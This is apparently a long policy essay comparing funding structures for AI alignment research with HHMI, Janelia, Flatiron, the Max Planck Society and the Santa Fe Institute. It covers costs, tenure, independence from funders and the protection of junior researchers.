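HHMI's figure covers a biology laboratory, and alignment researchers have different costs. Anthropic budgets about $15,000 a month, or $180,000 a year, for each fellow's computing. At that rate, a group of three would spend $540,000 of its yearly $1.29 million on computing and have about $750,000 left for salaries and overheads. A theorist with one assistant might need only $500,000 a year. If half of the 20 researchers were theorists on that budget, the seven-year cost would fall to $125 million and the endowment to about $357 million.

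### Choosing people and keeping them

Few alignment researchers have long publication records to judge, and Anthropic says applicants to its fellowship do not need a doctorate, published papers or previous experience in machine learning.

A funder could test researchers before making a long commitment. Giving 40 people $150,000 a year for three years, about what AI2050 pays early-career researchers, would cost $18 million, a tenth as much as the 20 appointments. The funder could then appoint the best half. A shorter trial would save time but reveal less. More than 65% of Anthropic's fellows have published work from their four months, which is good evidence that they can carry out research. But Anthropic's mentors propose the projects, so the fellowship is a weaker test of whether someone can find a good problem alone. Person-based appointments rely on that ability, so a trial for them should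 let candidates choose their own questions.

Nominations could also narrow the range of research approaches. Alignment researchers disagree about which methods will work on more capable systems, and a jury drawn from one camp may see the best people in another as misguided. Several small juries with different views, each filling a few posts, would be less likely to exclude a whole approach.

Pay is a harder problem. Over 35% of past Anthropic fellows later joined the company full-time. This partly reflects how the programme recruits, but it also suggests that developers can easily hire people after a short fellowship. An $80,000 postdoctoral stipend is a poor counteroffer. A $400,000 salary would be more competitive and take less than a third of an HHMI-sized budget, but developers can offer their most sought-after researchers far more.

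The scheme would therefore have to attract people who value freedom and security more than the highest pay. Myers and Tham suspect that grant design affects who applies more than how recipients work. In their survey, the fifth of professors whose circumstances most favoured time over money would give up about $71,000 for an extra year, while the fifth whose circumstances least favoured it would give up $44,000. But professors with a stronger preference for time also tended to be more averse to risk. Long, secure appointments could attract cautious people to a scheme meant to encourage boldness, so the selection panel would need to look for boldness directly.

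### Seven years and short timelines

Some forecasters expect AI to match the best human researchers within two or three years. If they are right, most of a seven-year appointment starting in January 2027 would fall after the period that matters most.

The freedom to switch projects is especially useful when AI progress can make a project obsolete within months. If progress slows, the funder still has an experienced group and doesn't need to recruit another.

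Researchers could also be allowed to spend their $9 million early if agreed signs of rapid progress appeared. If all 20 spent it over three years, the scheme would cost $60 million a year. That is nearly 12% of the $514 million endowment, so the fund would have to spend some of its capital and hold enough investments that it could sell quickly. This would be easier with a $180 million fund set up to pay for one term, provided that it held cash or short-term bonds. A funder who takes short timelines seriously may therefore do better to pay for long appointments from a fund designed to be spent down than from a permanent endowment.

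Even with this flexibility, long terms would have some drawbacks. Professors in the survey cared less about speed when they imagined longer grants. The effect was small, but it is undesirable for work that may have a deadline.

### Universities, teams and computers

HHMI investigators can stay where they are because they already have laboratories, students and university posts. An alignment researcher who depends on a host institution gets the same support but needs the host's cooperation. For the Buterin fellowship, Albany set an internal deadline more than two weeks before the funder's and asked applicants to go through its research office. Schmidt Sciences pays its safety grants to institutions. *The Science of Trustworthy AI Research Agenda* (2026), from Schmidt Sciences, requires a check that foreign recipients are equivalent to US public charities. A professor can manage these steps,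 but they can exclude someone with no institution.

The funder could employ the researchers directly and let them keep their appointments if they moved. Some funders already deal directly with individuals. The European AI Fund's fellowship on AI and market power is open only to individuals, and a host is optional, according to its *FAQ*. But policy researchers may need little more than a salary and a desk, while a group that runs experiments on AI models needs engineers, computing contracts and secure storage. A funder that provided all this for 20 researchers would start to resemble an institute. As a middle option, Arc lets its investigators hold university posts while working in its laboratories.

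Some alignment research also needs more than any individual budget can buy. When OpenAI gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, it argued that companies like itself are best placed to do research that requires the most capable models and a lot of computing power. It saw a larger role for outsiders in theory and exploratory work. This division of labour suits OpenAI, since it would leave much of the research on the newest models to the companies that sell them, but individual budgets do limit what outsiders can study.

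For its safety grants, Schmidt Sciences prefers proposals that involve several laboratories, and it expects to support shared computing. Researchers with personal appointments could also pool money if they chose to collaborate. If five of them each contributed $300,000, they would have $1.5 million a year for computing and a few engineers. If a project needed 20 people to follow one plan for years, a team hired for that purpose would be better, because each appointee would be free to switch to another problem.

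### Protection from the funder

Suppose a researcher in the second year of a seven-year appointment shows that the funder's favourite alignment method fails. If the contract allows dismissal only for misconduct, the researcher has five more years of support, or seven with a wind-down like HHMI's. A researcher on a project grant of one to three years would have to apply for new funding much sooner.

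A long-term appointment protects a researcher less at renewal, when the funder can reject someone over unwelcome findings and give another reason. Outside reviewers help, as they do at HHMI, but in a small field many of them may depend on the same funder. The funder could let a separate body choose the reviewers and bind itself to accept the reviewers' decision. When OpenAI donated to The Alignment Project, it left the choice of projects to the existing selection process, and a funder could leave the choice of researchers to others in the same way.

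AI2050 has less separation of this kind. Its co-chair, James Manyika, was a senior vice president at Google when Schmidt Sciences announced the 2024 fellows, and *MIT affiliates named 2026 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Fellows* (Moore and Halpern, 2026) still describes him as co-chair. There is no sign that Google has influenced the awards, and the publication rule makes it harder to suppress a result. Still, a researcher who mainly studied the safety of Google's models would have reason to want a different selection committee.

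Even a fair review can't renew an appointment if the programme has closed. The Future of Life Institute will take no fellowship applications in autumn 2026 while it reassesses the programme, according to its *Fellowships* page, which gives no date for resuming them. The institute does not connect the pause to anything its fellows published, but a patron who pays year by year could end a programme for any reason. Transferring the full $180 million to an independent body at the start would protect all 20 researchers for one term, but later terms would need an endowment or a second backer.

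## Research campuses run by their own funder

A funder that provides laboratories, engineers and computers as well as salaries ends up running an institute, as HHMI does at Janelia and the Simons Foundation does at Flatiron. Scientists at both can work for years without applying for a grant, alongside engineers who build and maintain their tools. But their funder is also their employer, so it can redirect the whole institute, as HHMI did at Janelia in June 2026.

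### How Janelia works

In 2001 HHMI considered adding 60 investigators to the 300 it already supported, but decided to build a campus instead. Gerald Rubin, the geneticist who took charge of the planning, looked for models among laboratories with exceptional records, mainly Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, and the Medical Research Council Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, England. Both had internal funding, excellent support facilities, limited tenure, and small groups whose leaders still did experiments. HHMI adopted all of these features, according to Janelia Research Campus. HHMI set aside about $500 million and planned for 24 teams of at most six people, according to Physics Today's *New Hughes center a biological reflection of the old Bell Labs*.

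HHMI settled these rules before it chose any research areas. After construction began, it held workshops to pick two: how circuits of neurons store and process information, and new imaging methods. Both seemed underfunded relative to their promise, and both needed biologists and instrument builders to work together. The campus opened in 2006.

In *Looking back and looking forward at Janelia*, a 2019 review of the campus, Rubin and HHMI president Erin O'Shea counted 190 people working under 41 group leaders, or between four and five each. They estimated that a new group leader with two staff could do as much as a university group of five, because the leader has no grants to write and can get help from shared experts in microscopy, software, instrument design and animal care. Many of these experts have long careers at Janelia. Three quarters of the researchers there with six-figure salaries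 were not group leaders.

Nobody at Janelia has tenure, and many recruits gave it up to come. Under the 2019 plan, a new group leader who passes the first review gets a larger group, and after ten years can compete to take HHMI funding to another institution as an investigator. Those who don't succeed get two years of transitional money, about $1.5 million. Senior group leaders have seven-year terms, renewable once.

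HHMI pays for all the research and does not let group leaders take outside grants. According to HHMI, Rubin thought that grant committees were too conservative and that reviews every three to five years discouraged risky projects.

### Janelia's tools and how to judge them

The small groups were good at inventing tools but often could not produce them on a large scale. Janelia therefore created project teams, which turn promising laboratory prototypes into tools other scientists can use. A project scientist leads each team, and its staff have different skills from the people who will use the tool. The team that makes sensors of brain activity, for example, consists largely of protein engineers.

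Janelia's best-known product is GCaMP, a family of proteins that light up when a neuron is active. By 2019 a repository had sent out more than 4,800 copies of DNA containing the GCaMP genes. Janelia had also sent its fluorescent dyes to more than 900 laboratories, and companies had begun selling four of its microscopes or were about to. Another project team maps the wiring of the fruit fly's nervous system. It led a decade-long partnership with Google that produced a complete map for the male fly, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*. A university group would have had to renew an ordinary project grant at least once to finish a map like that.

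Rubin and O'Shea judged Janelia highly successful from HHMI's point of view. They were confident that it passed the "deletion test", meaning that other institutions would not have done the same work in the same period. But Rubin directed Janelia and O'Shea ran HHMI, its funder, and they published the review in a journal that HHMI had helped to found. They also conceded that it would take another decade to see how important the tools were.

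The distribution figures are better evidence than the authors' opinion because outside laboratories chose to use the tools. But the figures don't show whether somebody else would have built the tools, or whether HHMI could have spent the money better. At HHMI's 2021 rate of about $1.3 million a year per investigator, Janelia's $130 million budget would pay for about 100 more investigators. Nobody has compared the campus with that alternative, and doing so would be hard with a single campus and no control group.

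Rubin and O'Shea found that without constant pressure from managers, Janelia drifted towards ordinary academic habits. People increasingly protected successful programmes and documented their own achievements, at the expense of risky joint work. This part of the review is more convincing than the rest because Rubin and O'Shea had little reason to invent a problem.

HHMI's remedy was the 15-year limit on research areas. If an area succeeded, other funders would take it up, and if it failed, Janelia should give it up. Nobody could predict when either would happen, so a fixed term was simpler. Once three areas were running, a new one would replace an old one every five years. Tool-building and theory groups would continue outside this cycle.

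### The change of direction in 2026

Janelia did not keep to the schedule. It opened a programme on the brain mechanisms of cognition in 2019 and another on the physiology of cells in 2022. *Janelia sunsets rodent work, launches transparent fish project* (McMurray, 2026) reported that Janelia decided in June 2026 to close both, after about seven and four years respectively.

Their replacement is a study of *Danionella*, a tiny fish that stays transparent as an adult, so researchers can watch its whole brain at work. Janelia's leaders expect the number of scientists working on it to grow from about 10 to 100 or more, according to NPR's *Is a transparent fish the future of brain science?* A grant agency could hardly move so many people into a new subject so quickly, because it would have to wait for them to apply. The goal is still distant, and O'Shea told NPR she would be ecstatic to understand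 one complex behaviour, such as schooling, within ten years.

The change also ends Janelia's work on rodents. Six to eight laboratories have about three years to finish their projects and find new positions, with an extra $1 million each. Janelia offered to let other groups switch to the new projects. "All promises of long-term stability have been broken," one departing group leader told McMurray. This scientist had spent four or five years setting up experiments that had not yet produced many papers, and now had to compete for university jobs without a record of outside grants. Both departing scientists McMurray quoted asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation.

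Janelia had encouraged slow, risky work and prohibited outside grants, so these scientists had less to show another employer than if they had spent the same years at a university. HHMI's change in strategy forced people on its own campus to move but did not affect its investigators and fellows at other institutions.

Rubin defended the decision with the deletion test, saying that the scientists in the two programmes were "first-rate" but that other institutions could do their work. That may be correct, but HHMI set the test, applied it and decided what followed. The reviewers had used the same test to show that Janelia was succeeding, and the test can justify closing almost any programme that other institutions begin to imitate.

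Neuroscientists elsewhere disagree about the new project. Kenneth Miller of Columbia University thought Janelia had probably picked the right animal, while Nick Steinmetz of the University of Washington questioned spending so much on a niche subject when research money is scarce. It will take years of results to settle this. Weir's *Janelia Farm staffing up* quotes an early rule of thumb for Janelia that it might take five years to know whether work was going in the right direction and ten to know whether it had accomplished anything. Janelia decided to close the cell physiology programme before it was five years old.

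The 15-year plan was for a research subject, while the scientists' contracts lasted five years at a time, so the contract matters more to anyone considering a job at such a campus. The extra payments to the rodent laboratories total $6 million to $8 million, about 5 or 6% of one year's operating budget. HHMI will also have to support these laboratories until they leave. It can easily afford to change its plans, but much of the burden falls on the departing scientists.

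### Artificial intelligence at Janelia

HHMI had already begun another change of direction at Janelia in 2024, when it announced AI@HHMI, a ten-year, $500 million programme to use AI at every stage of biological research. The programme is centred at Janelia but also funds laboratories elsewhere. Its average of $50 million a year is large relative to Janelia's $130 million budget.

Janelia's second new project in 2026 is an AI system that would help scientists form hypotheses, design experiments and interpret data. The staff will test it first on fruit flies and larval zebrafish, then use it on the far larger datasets from *Danionella*. It is too early to know whether this will work.

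Anthropic has also formed a partnership with HHMI, according to Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026). A biology campus can treat an AI developer much like any other equipment supplier, but an alignment institute could not, because some of its staff might need to publish unwelcome findings about that developer's models. If the institute's owner negotiated the partnership, those researchers would have no separate employer to support them.

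### Permanent software staff at Flatiron

Flatiron grew out of a problem with scientific software. At a university, a graduate student often writes the program that a laboratory uses to analyse its data. When the student leaves, the laboratory may have nobody who knows how to repair or improve the program. Grants rarely pay for maintenance, and doing it does little for an academic career.

At a meeting in 2012, the mathematician Ingrid Daubechies proposed an institute to build mathematical tools and software for large scientific datasets. The Simons Foundation opened a small centre for biological data in 2013 and expanded it into the Flatiron Institute in 2016. In *Dedicated to computation* (Banks, 2017), David Spergel, who led the astrophysics centre, described a plan for about 250 people in four departments of around 60, on a budget of $80 million a year. By 2020 Flatiron employed more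 than 150 scientists and software engineers.

The Flatiron Institute's scientists are full-time employees of the Simons Foundation, according to the foundation's *Flatiron Institute*. The foundation's *Careers* compares the institute's open-ended research posts to tenured university positions in rank, but this doesn't guarantee that a centre will stay open.

Flatiron also offers software specialists a scientific career. At its mathematics centre, research scientists who specialize in software earn $155,000 to $215,000 a year, on the same pay scale as other research scientists, according to the Flatiron Institute's *Research Scientist/Research Scientist* (2025). They lead their own research, receive a budget for it and help choose new staff. The astrophysics centre has a separate postdoctoral post for writing scientific software. It has also advertised for an engineer to improve and maintain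 Astropy, a package used by astronomers everywhere, according to the Flatiron Institute's *Software Engineer, Astropy*. These advertisements are firmer evidence than the foundation's anniversary book because they commit the foundation to particular jobs and salaries.

A separate group, the Scientific Computing Core, runs the institute's computers and helps researchers adapt their programs to run on them. Scientists usually write a first version on a laptop, and it often needs changes before it runs well on thousands of processors. In 2020 nine people did this work for the whole institute. The computing cluster has grown from about 4,200 processor cores in Flatiron's early days to 65,000.

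With this support, researchers can take on projects that are too large for one group or that need attention for many years. Olga Troyanskaya, who led Flatiron's genomics group, had wanted since becoming a professor to build a public database of how genes work together in human tissues. She and her colleagues built it at Flatiron from thousands of datasets. Other teams have written open-source libraries for simulating large quantum systems and software that separates the signals of individual neurons in electrode recordings. The astrophysicist Rachel Somerville described the centre's work on galaxy formation as too big for any one researcher. It has to connect events at the scale of single stars with others across billions of light years.

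All these examples come from the foundation or its staff. They make it plausible that permanent engineers allow different kinds of projects, but not that Flatiron produces more per dollar than universities would with the same money for software staff. A useful test would be to give some university departments permanent engineers and compare how long their software stayed in use.

Flatiron has changed direction mainly by adding fields. When the foundation launched the institute, it had not chosen the subject of the fourth centre. It later chose mathematics, then added neuroscience and a smaller initiative on catalysis. All four centres that existed in 2020 still appear among its research fields in late 2026, according to the Simons Foundation. Its scientists have therefore not faced a change like Janelia's, but the foundation has the same power to make one. Jim Simons, who died in 2024, liked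 to leave decisions to the centre heads, and the trustees are not obliged to do the same.

Flatiron's staff would probably have more to fall back on than Janelia's if they lost their posts. Many of its senior researchers hold joint appointments at nearby universities such as Columbia and Princeton, according to the Simons Foundation's *Flatiron Institute Inaugural Celebration*, and they may take part in grant applications there. Janelia chose a site 55 kilometres from Washington partly to avoid academic habits. It houses more than a quarter of its staff, so a scientist who loses a post there may have to find a new laboratory, salary and home.

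### Alignment work that would suit a campus

The alignment research most similar to Janelia's and Flatiron's work consists of large experiments and shared tools. Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside AI models, need software that keeps working as models grow and change. Other researchers train models with deliberate flaws to check whether safety tests can detect those flaws. A laboratory could build one such model for a single paper, but a project team could build, test and update a collection of them for other researchers, much as Janelia did with its sensors.

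Flatiron's original plan came to about $320,000 a year per person. At that rate, an institute spending $30 million a year could employ about 94 people. Adding the $180,000 a year that Anthropic budgets for each fellow's computing would reduce this to 60, still enough for several research groups and a shared engineering team.

Theorists would gain much less from a campus. They need few engineers and little equipment, so they would take on the risk of depending on a single employer for benefits they could mostly get from a long personal appointment. A campus is also a poor place to test the assumptions behind its owner's strategy, because researchers who reported a serious flaw might cause the owner to close their colleagues' programmes or their own.

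Putting most of an alignment budget into a campus with one management and a few research areas would also be risky, because there is so little agreement about methods. HHMI spent just under 15% of its operating budget on Janelia in 2019 and more on investigators elsewhere. An alignment funder could divide its money similarly, paying for a central engineering team and for researchers at other institutions who use its tools but don't depend on it for their jobs.

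The ability to redirect research quickly is more useful in AI than in neuroscience, because projects go out of date sooner. The funder could keep that flexibility and still protect its staff by guaranteeing their salaries for a fixed period without fixing what they research. It would need to set the money aside in advance. Giving ten groups the $1.5 million each of transitional support in Janelia's 2019 plan would take $15 million, half the annual budget of a $30 million institute. Contracts could also let departing researchers take their data and software with them and apply for outside grants as soon as the funder announced a closure.

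## Directors with lasting public money at the Max Planck Society

Each director at the Max Planck Society decides what a department will study, and normally keeps the department and its core funding until retirement. At Janelia, by contrast, rodent researchers have to leave because HHMI decided that the campus would study something else. Core funding is money that the recipient can divide as it sees fit, and German taxpayers provide most of it under multi-year agreements. This gives directors unusually lasting freedom, but the junior scientists who work for them have much less.

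### The Harnack principle

In 1909 the theologian Adolf von Harnack proposed a new kind of research society for Germany. He became the first president of the Kaiser Wilhelm Society that resulted, and its successor, the Max Planck Society, was founded in 1948. Under the Harnack principle, the society finds an outstanding scientist and builds an institute around that person, instead of choosing a subject and advertising for a director. According to the Max Planck Society, directors define their own research subjects and pick their own staff. Many institutes now have several directors, so in practice the principle often applies to a department rather than to a whole institute.

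The society looks for candidates itself. Its senior scientists discuss possible fields and people and ask outside experts for assessments. The appointment then goes to the society's Senate, which includes politicians and business leaders as well as scientists. A new director negotiates a budget, staff and space, and can start work without writing a grant application. Institutes manage their own budgets and may supplement them with project grants, according to the Max Planck Society's *Max Planck Institutes and Experts*.

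One benefit is the freedom to change subject. The director Arturo Zychlinsky told de Knecht (2018), in *A different kind of excellence*, that for a scientist who relied on outside grants, "drastically switching your research topic would never be possible". Capecchi's gene-targeting work is a counterexample, but a Max Planck director could have done the same work without risking any core funding.

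Outside scientists review each institute every few years. A poor review can bring criticism or a smaller budget, but it does not routinely end a director's appointment, which makes the society more lenient than HHMI.

The society's main chance to change course comes when a director retires. The Institute for the History of Science in Berlin opened in 1994 under Lorraine Daston and Jürgen Renn, and other directors now lead its two departments. Sometimes the society changes a whole institute's subject. Its institute in Jena studied economics until 2014, then human history, and since 2022 has studied how people have changed the Earth. The society also closes institutes, for example when universities have widely taken up their field, according to the Max Planck Institute of Molecular Plant Physiology's *The MPG*. This resembles Janelia's deletion test, but the society can often wait for a retirement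 before applying it.

### Where the money comes from

The Max Planck Society received €2.2 billion in core public funding in 2025, according to its annual accounts (*Jahresabschluss*). The federal government and the states each pay half of the basic grant, except at the plasma physics institute, where the federal government pays 90%. The figures for 2023 come from the society's *Annual Financial Statements* for 2024.

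| € million | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core public funding | 2,100 | 2,153 | 2,212 |
| Project grants | 284 | 310 | 344 |
| The society's own private capital, at year end | 516 | 496 | 515 |

The Max Planck Society employs more than 21,500 people, according to its *Facts & Figures*, and has 84 institutes and facilities, according to its *Profile and vision*. On average, each has roughly €26 million in core funding and 250 employees. The average funding is close to that of the $30 million institute in the earlier examples, though the plasma physics institute receives €132 million.

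The Max Planck Society relies on the Pact for Research and Innovation rather than an endowment. Its private capital would cover less than three months of core funding, and at a 5% payout rate the society would need an endowment of about €44 billion to replace that funding. The federal and state governments began the pact with the main German research organizations in 2005, according to *Pakt für Forschung und Innovation* (2021) by the GWK, the conference where federal and state ministers coordinate research funding. The governments promised funding growth of 5% a year from 2011 to 2015, the GWK announced, and the present agreement, which runs to 2030, provides 3%.

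A promise of 3% growth protects a budget from sudden political cuts but not from inflation. German consumer prices rose by almost 7% in 2022, so the society's money bought less that year even though the governments kept this promise. Project grants have grown by 21% in two years, compared with 5% for core funding. Project grants are still only about 13% of the two combined, but if the trend continues, outside funders will have more influence over what the institutes study.

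Several arrangements keep ministries out of research choices. The governments set the total and its growth, and the society divides the money among its institutes. The society is a private association, not a government agency, and the German constitution protects freedom of research. Public bodies often have to return money they have not spent by the end of the year, which encourages hurried purchases. The society can carry some over, so directors can save for expensive equipment. At the end of 2025 it had €245 million of approved funding available in this way, about 11% of a year's core funding.

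Public money gives directors lasting independence only while the state accepts limits on its power. In 1933 the Kaiser Wilhelm Society, which had the same director-centred structure, dismissed Jewish scientists under Nazi law. Fritz Haber, who directed its institute for physical chemistry, resigned when told to dismiss his Jewish staff.

The society funds its neurobiology institute in Bonn differently from its other institutes, by using up the assets it took over from a foundation called caesar. This is a spend-down inside a permanent organization, which will presumably need other money for the institute when the assets run out.

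### Prizes and citations

The society counts 31 Nobel laureates among its scientists. Its president shared a tally of 66 Max Planck researchers among the most cited in their fields worldwide (Cramer, 2025), which made the society the only German institution in the global top ten.

As with HHMI's Nobel Prizes, these totals partly reflect whom the society chose to hire. The society is also very large, so it would have many prize winners even if its structure added nothing.

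Svante Pääbo's career shows why it is hard to judge how much secure funding matters. Pääbo became a founding director of the society's institute for evolutionary anthropology in Leipzig in 1997, published a draft of the Neanderthal genome with colleagues in 2010 and won a Nobel Prize in 2022. Secure funding very probably helped, because thirteen years is a long time to pursue one goal on project grants. But Pääbo was already a leader in the study of ancient DNA in 1997 and might have found the money elsewhere.

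A better test would compare the later work of scientists who accepted a director's post with that of scientists who turned one down. The society must know who declined. Both groups would have passed the same selection, though they would still differ because people with excellent laboratories have less reason to move.

### Junior researchers who depend on one director

A director who controls a department's subject and budget usually also decides whose contract to renew. Doctoral and postdoctoral researchers need the director's good opinion for their next job as well. If the relationship goes wrong, they may have nowhere else to go within the institute.

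In 2018, two bullying scandals involving directors led the society to commission a staff survey. Of the more than 9,000 people who took part, one in ten had experienced bullying in the previous twelve months and one in five over a longer period, according to Chemistry World's *Thousands of researchers asked about working culture following public reports of bullying*. The society then introduced a code of conduct and an internal investigations unit.

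In March 2025 the broadcaster DW and the magazine *Der Spiegel* published a joint investigation based on interviews with more than 30 scientists. According to DW's *Uncovered* (2025), over half described experiencing or witnessing misconduct by senior staff, often directors. One former doctoral researcher said a director had threatened to withhold contract extensions, which foreign researchers needed to keep their residence permits. The society would not comment on anonymous allegations. It said it protects the identity of people who report misconduct and can examine anonymous complaints, but it refused to disclose how many it had received or what became of them.

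The society took *Der Spiegel* to court over its criticism of the complaints procedure, and won. In December 2025 an appeal court in Munich found that the magazine had made false claims about two cases and had distorted the society's response, according to the Max Planck Society's *Court dismisses SPIEGEL’s appeal* (2026). In one case, a postdoctoral researcher had contacted the society's outside law firm but had not told it about the incidents in the article. *Der Spiegel* corrected its text and accepted the ruling. DW described what appears to be the same case, so that part of DW's report should be read with caution. By the society's own account, the ruling was about how it handled complaints and did not settle how directors had treated their staff.

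*The Max Planck Survey Report 2024*, by the postdocs' own network, Max Planck PostdocNet, suggests that bullying by directors is less common than the interviews might imply. Of the 872 postdocs who answered in 2024, 8% said they had been bullied in their current position, and only a third of those named their direct supervisor. Four out of five would recommend a postdoc at the society. The network concluded that its data did not show a systematic problem. These figures do not prove that bullying has declined since 2019, because the earlier survey covered all staff and asked about different periods. Fewer than a third of the society's roughly 3,000 postdocs answered, and the survey excluded those who had already left because of bullying.

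The complaints system looks weaker than the society's reply suggests. A quarter of the postdocs did not know where to report misconduct. Those who had reported bullying were generally dissatisfied with the process, according to Max Planck PostdocNet (2025). The network credits the society with adding contact points and making them more visible, but wants people from outside the society to sit on complaints committees.

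In BuzzFeed News' *She Is The World's Most Renowned Empathy Researcher*, the Max Planck Society says it learned of allegations against a director only through an external assessment in 2017. The director rejected the accusations but admitted to communicating badly under stress.

The rules that keep ministries at a distance also make it harder for anyone to supervise the society. According to DW, Germany's Federal Court of Audit said in 2024 that the society lacked a proper supervisory body and that "the president supervises his own actions". A government could require an independent complaints body without gaining any say over research, so protecting staff better need not limit directors' scientific freedom.

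### A director for alignment research

Lasting core funding would suit an alignment researcher with an unfashionable idea that needs a small team and many years. Suppose a department costs $5 million a year and its director, appointed at 45, retires at 67. If unspent money earns 5% a year above inflation, the funder would need:

5 years: about $22 million

22 years: about $66 million

permanently: $5 million / 5% = $100 million

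Supporting one director until retirement therefore costs about two thirds as much as endowing the department. A funder willing to do the former might reasonably pay the rest, so that a new subject can be chosen each time a director retires. But funders who doubt that alignment research will matter in ten years should do neither.

The main scientific risk is that the director is wrong. Freedom to change subject helps only if the director sees the need, and somebody who won the post for developing a method may be slow to give it up. Several directors reduce the risk. If each has a 25% chance of finding a useful approach, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of four succeeds is:

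1 − 0.75⁴ = 68%

The chances would not be independent if one jury with a single view of alignment chose all four directors. The institute would also change slowly, because four directors serving 22 years each and retiring at even intervals would leave a vacancy only every five or six years. The Max Planck Society has so many departments that some are always opening, but a new institute would have too few for that.

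A director's freedom to publish unwelcome results does not automatically extend to the rest of the department. A postdoc who finds that the director's favourite safety method fails may need that director to approve the paper and renew their contract. This could hide the kind of result that an independent alignment institute exists to produce. The institute could let junior researchers publish without a director's consent, have someone other than the director decide on renewals, and keep a central fund to pay researchers who want to move to another department.

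Appointing a director can also take years, because the society must agree on a field and persuade a leading scientist to move. That is a serious drawback if AI matches the best human researchers within two or three years.

The AI safety groups now linked to the society came about differently. Sahar Abdelnabi, Jonas Geiping and Maksym Andriushchenko lead groups at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, a separate AI research institute, and also belong to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems (ELLIS Institute Tübingen, 2026). Abdelnabi works on safe and cooperative AI agents, Geiping on safety and security in machine learning, and Andriushchenko on the alignment and evaluation of autonomous agents. Andriushchenko also led the AI capabilities chapter of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned (ELLIS Institute Tübingen, *ELLIS Institute PIs contribute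 to the International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko arrived in autumn 2025 as independent research group leaders, not directors, according to the Tübingen AI Center's *New Principal Investigators join the ELLIS Institute Tübingen*. They can choose their own research, and no one has to plan a department around them for the next two decades. The society has a larger centre for a related subject, the Center for Humans and Machines in Berlin. It studies, among other things, how AI makes dishonesty easier and shapes human culture, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Spotlight 2026* (2026).

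An alignment funder could start with group leaders, as Tübingen did, and give them five years of core funding. It could then offer a permanent department only to those whose methods still worked on newer AI systems.

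## The Santa Fe Institute and Arc Institute

The AI safety researchers in Tübingen belong to two institutes at once, and the Santa Fe Institute and the Arc Institute also share scientists with universities. Most of Santa Fe's affiliated scientists work at universities and come to New Mexico for short stays, so the institute avoids paying their salaries but gets little of their time. Arc's core investigators run their laboratories in Arc's own building in California and may also be professors at a nearby university. Arc pays for their research and relies on universities mainly for students and academic standing.

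### From a planned campus to a meeting place

In 1982 George Cowan, a chemist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, began weekly discussions with senior colleagues about problems that fell between academic disciplines. A physicist and a biologist who wanted to work together had to ask one department or the other for money, and neither department had much reason to pay. The group incorporated an institute in May 1984. With $50,000 from two foundations, it held two workshops that autumn and asked the roughly 60 participants what the institute should study.

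The founders wanted much more than a series of workshops. *The Santa Fe Institute's Economic and Geographical Influence on the Computational Bent* (Li Vigni, 2025) describes an early plan that called for $230 million, including $80 million for forty professorships, $60 million to hire a hundred scientists and $20 million for laboratories, offices and classrooms. The physicist Murray Gell-Mann hoped for an endowment of $300 million. The institute's entire budget was $83,000 in 1985 and $97,000 in 1986, according to *Conception to birth*, a history by German that the institute published. Most gifts were between $1,000 and $5,000, and many came from board members.

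Larger sums arrived in 1986 and 1987. The US Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation each agreed to give $250,000 a year. John Reed of the bank Citicorp wanted to know why its economists had not foreseen its losses in Latin America. He paid for a two-week workshop of ten economists and ten other scientists, then committed $1 million over four years to an economics programme. Together these sources provided about $750,000 a year, or a little over $2 million in today's money. That was enough for workshops and a few residents in a rented convent, but far too little for forty professors.

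The shortage of money also affected the science. Researchers who study complex systems, such as cities, markets and immune systems, rely heavily on computer models, and Li Vigni tries to explain why. Part of the reason is that most of the founders were physicists who liked computers, but they had also planned to do experiments and could not afford the laboratories. When the institute wanted to buy a house in a residential area in 1993, some neighbours objected, and the city allowed the move on condition that it had no laboratories there. The lack of money probably mattered more than this condition, because the institute had already gone nine years without a laboratory.

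### Few residents and many visitors

*Review of the Santa Fe Institute*, a Harvard study (Dillon, 2001), reports that by 2001 the institute had about 15 full-time scientists, no tenured posts and more than 100 visitors a year. The external faculty, now roughly 100 people, have their main jobs elsewhere, visit repeatedly and continue joint projects from their own universities between visits.

The institute arranged its building to encourage people to talk to each other. Offices opened onto large shared areas, and two people could share an office only if they worked on different problems or were at different stages of their careers. The physicist James Crutchfield told Dillon that at Berkeley he had been too busy to see colleagues in other departments, and sometimes talked to them only at conferences on the opposite coast. Senior physicists there had also advised him to choose between theory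 and experiment, but in Santa Fe he could combine subjects full-time.

Dillon and a colleague spent five days at the institute and interviewed 12 people, five of them administrators. They heard very few complaints, but they spoke only to people who were still there, so their account is better evidence of how the institute operated than of how successful it was. Growth had already made the institute harder to run on informal contact. Crutchfield counted about 50 researchers in residence and no longer knew them all.

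The institute's members disagreed about how long residents should stay. Gell-Mann told Web of Stories in 1997 that avoiding a large permanent staff had been wise as well as necessary, because it kept the institute flexible. But he called a recent decision to end all long-term senior posts "silly". He argued that ideas need some continuity and that few senior professors would leave a university without the prospect of a fairly long stay. His view seems to have prevailed in practice, since tax filings list the physicists Geoffrey West and Sidney Redner among the institute's best-paid staff in every year from 2015 to 2024.

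The Santa Fe Institute could change subjects easily because it had no departments to protect. It held a meeting on superstring theory in 1985, then moved towards adaptive systems and economics. In the early 1990s it was known for "artificial life", computer simulations of how living things organize themselves. By 2001 its main themes included networks, evolution and robustness (the ability of cells or societies to withstand damage). Later work has covered the growth of cities and the history of languages. Because most of the people involved had jobs elsewhere, the institute could make these changes without closing laboratories, which Janelia had to do.

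The same looseness made it hard to organize sustained work. The founders had planned formal research networks on subjects such as immunology and protein structure. "We tried, but we never got there," the physicist David Pines told German. The economics programme lasted. It had its own multi-year funding and a resident leader, the economist Brian Arthur.

### Living on gifts

The Santa Fe Institute has some endowed funds, including one for the president's professorship, but they do not cover its operating costs. The figures below come from ProPublica's *Santa Fe Institute*, a collection of the institute's tax filings. In these figures, contributions include grants.

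| $ million | Contributions | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9.8 | 10.5 | 47.0 |
| 2021 | 53.9 | 12.0 | 93.5 |
| 2022 | 8.4 | 15.4 | 83.1 |
| 2023 | 7.5 | 16.7 | 49.6 |
| 2024 | 47.3 | 17.0 | 84.4 |

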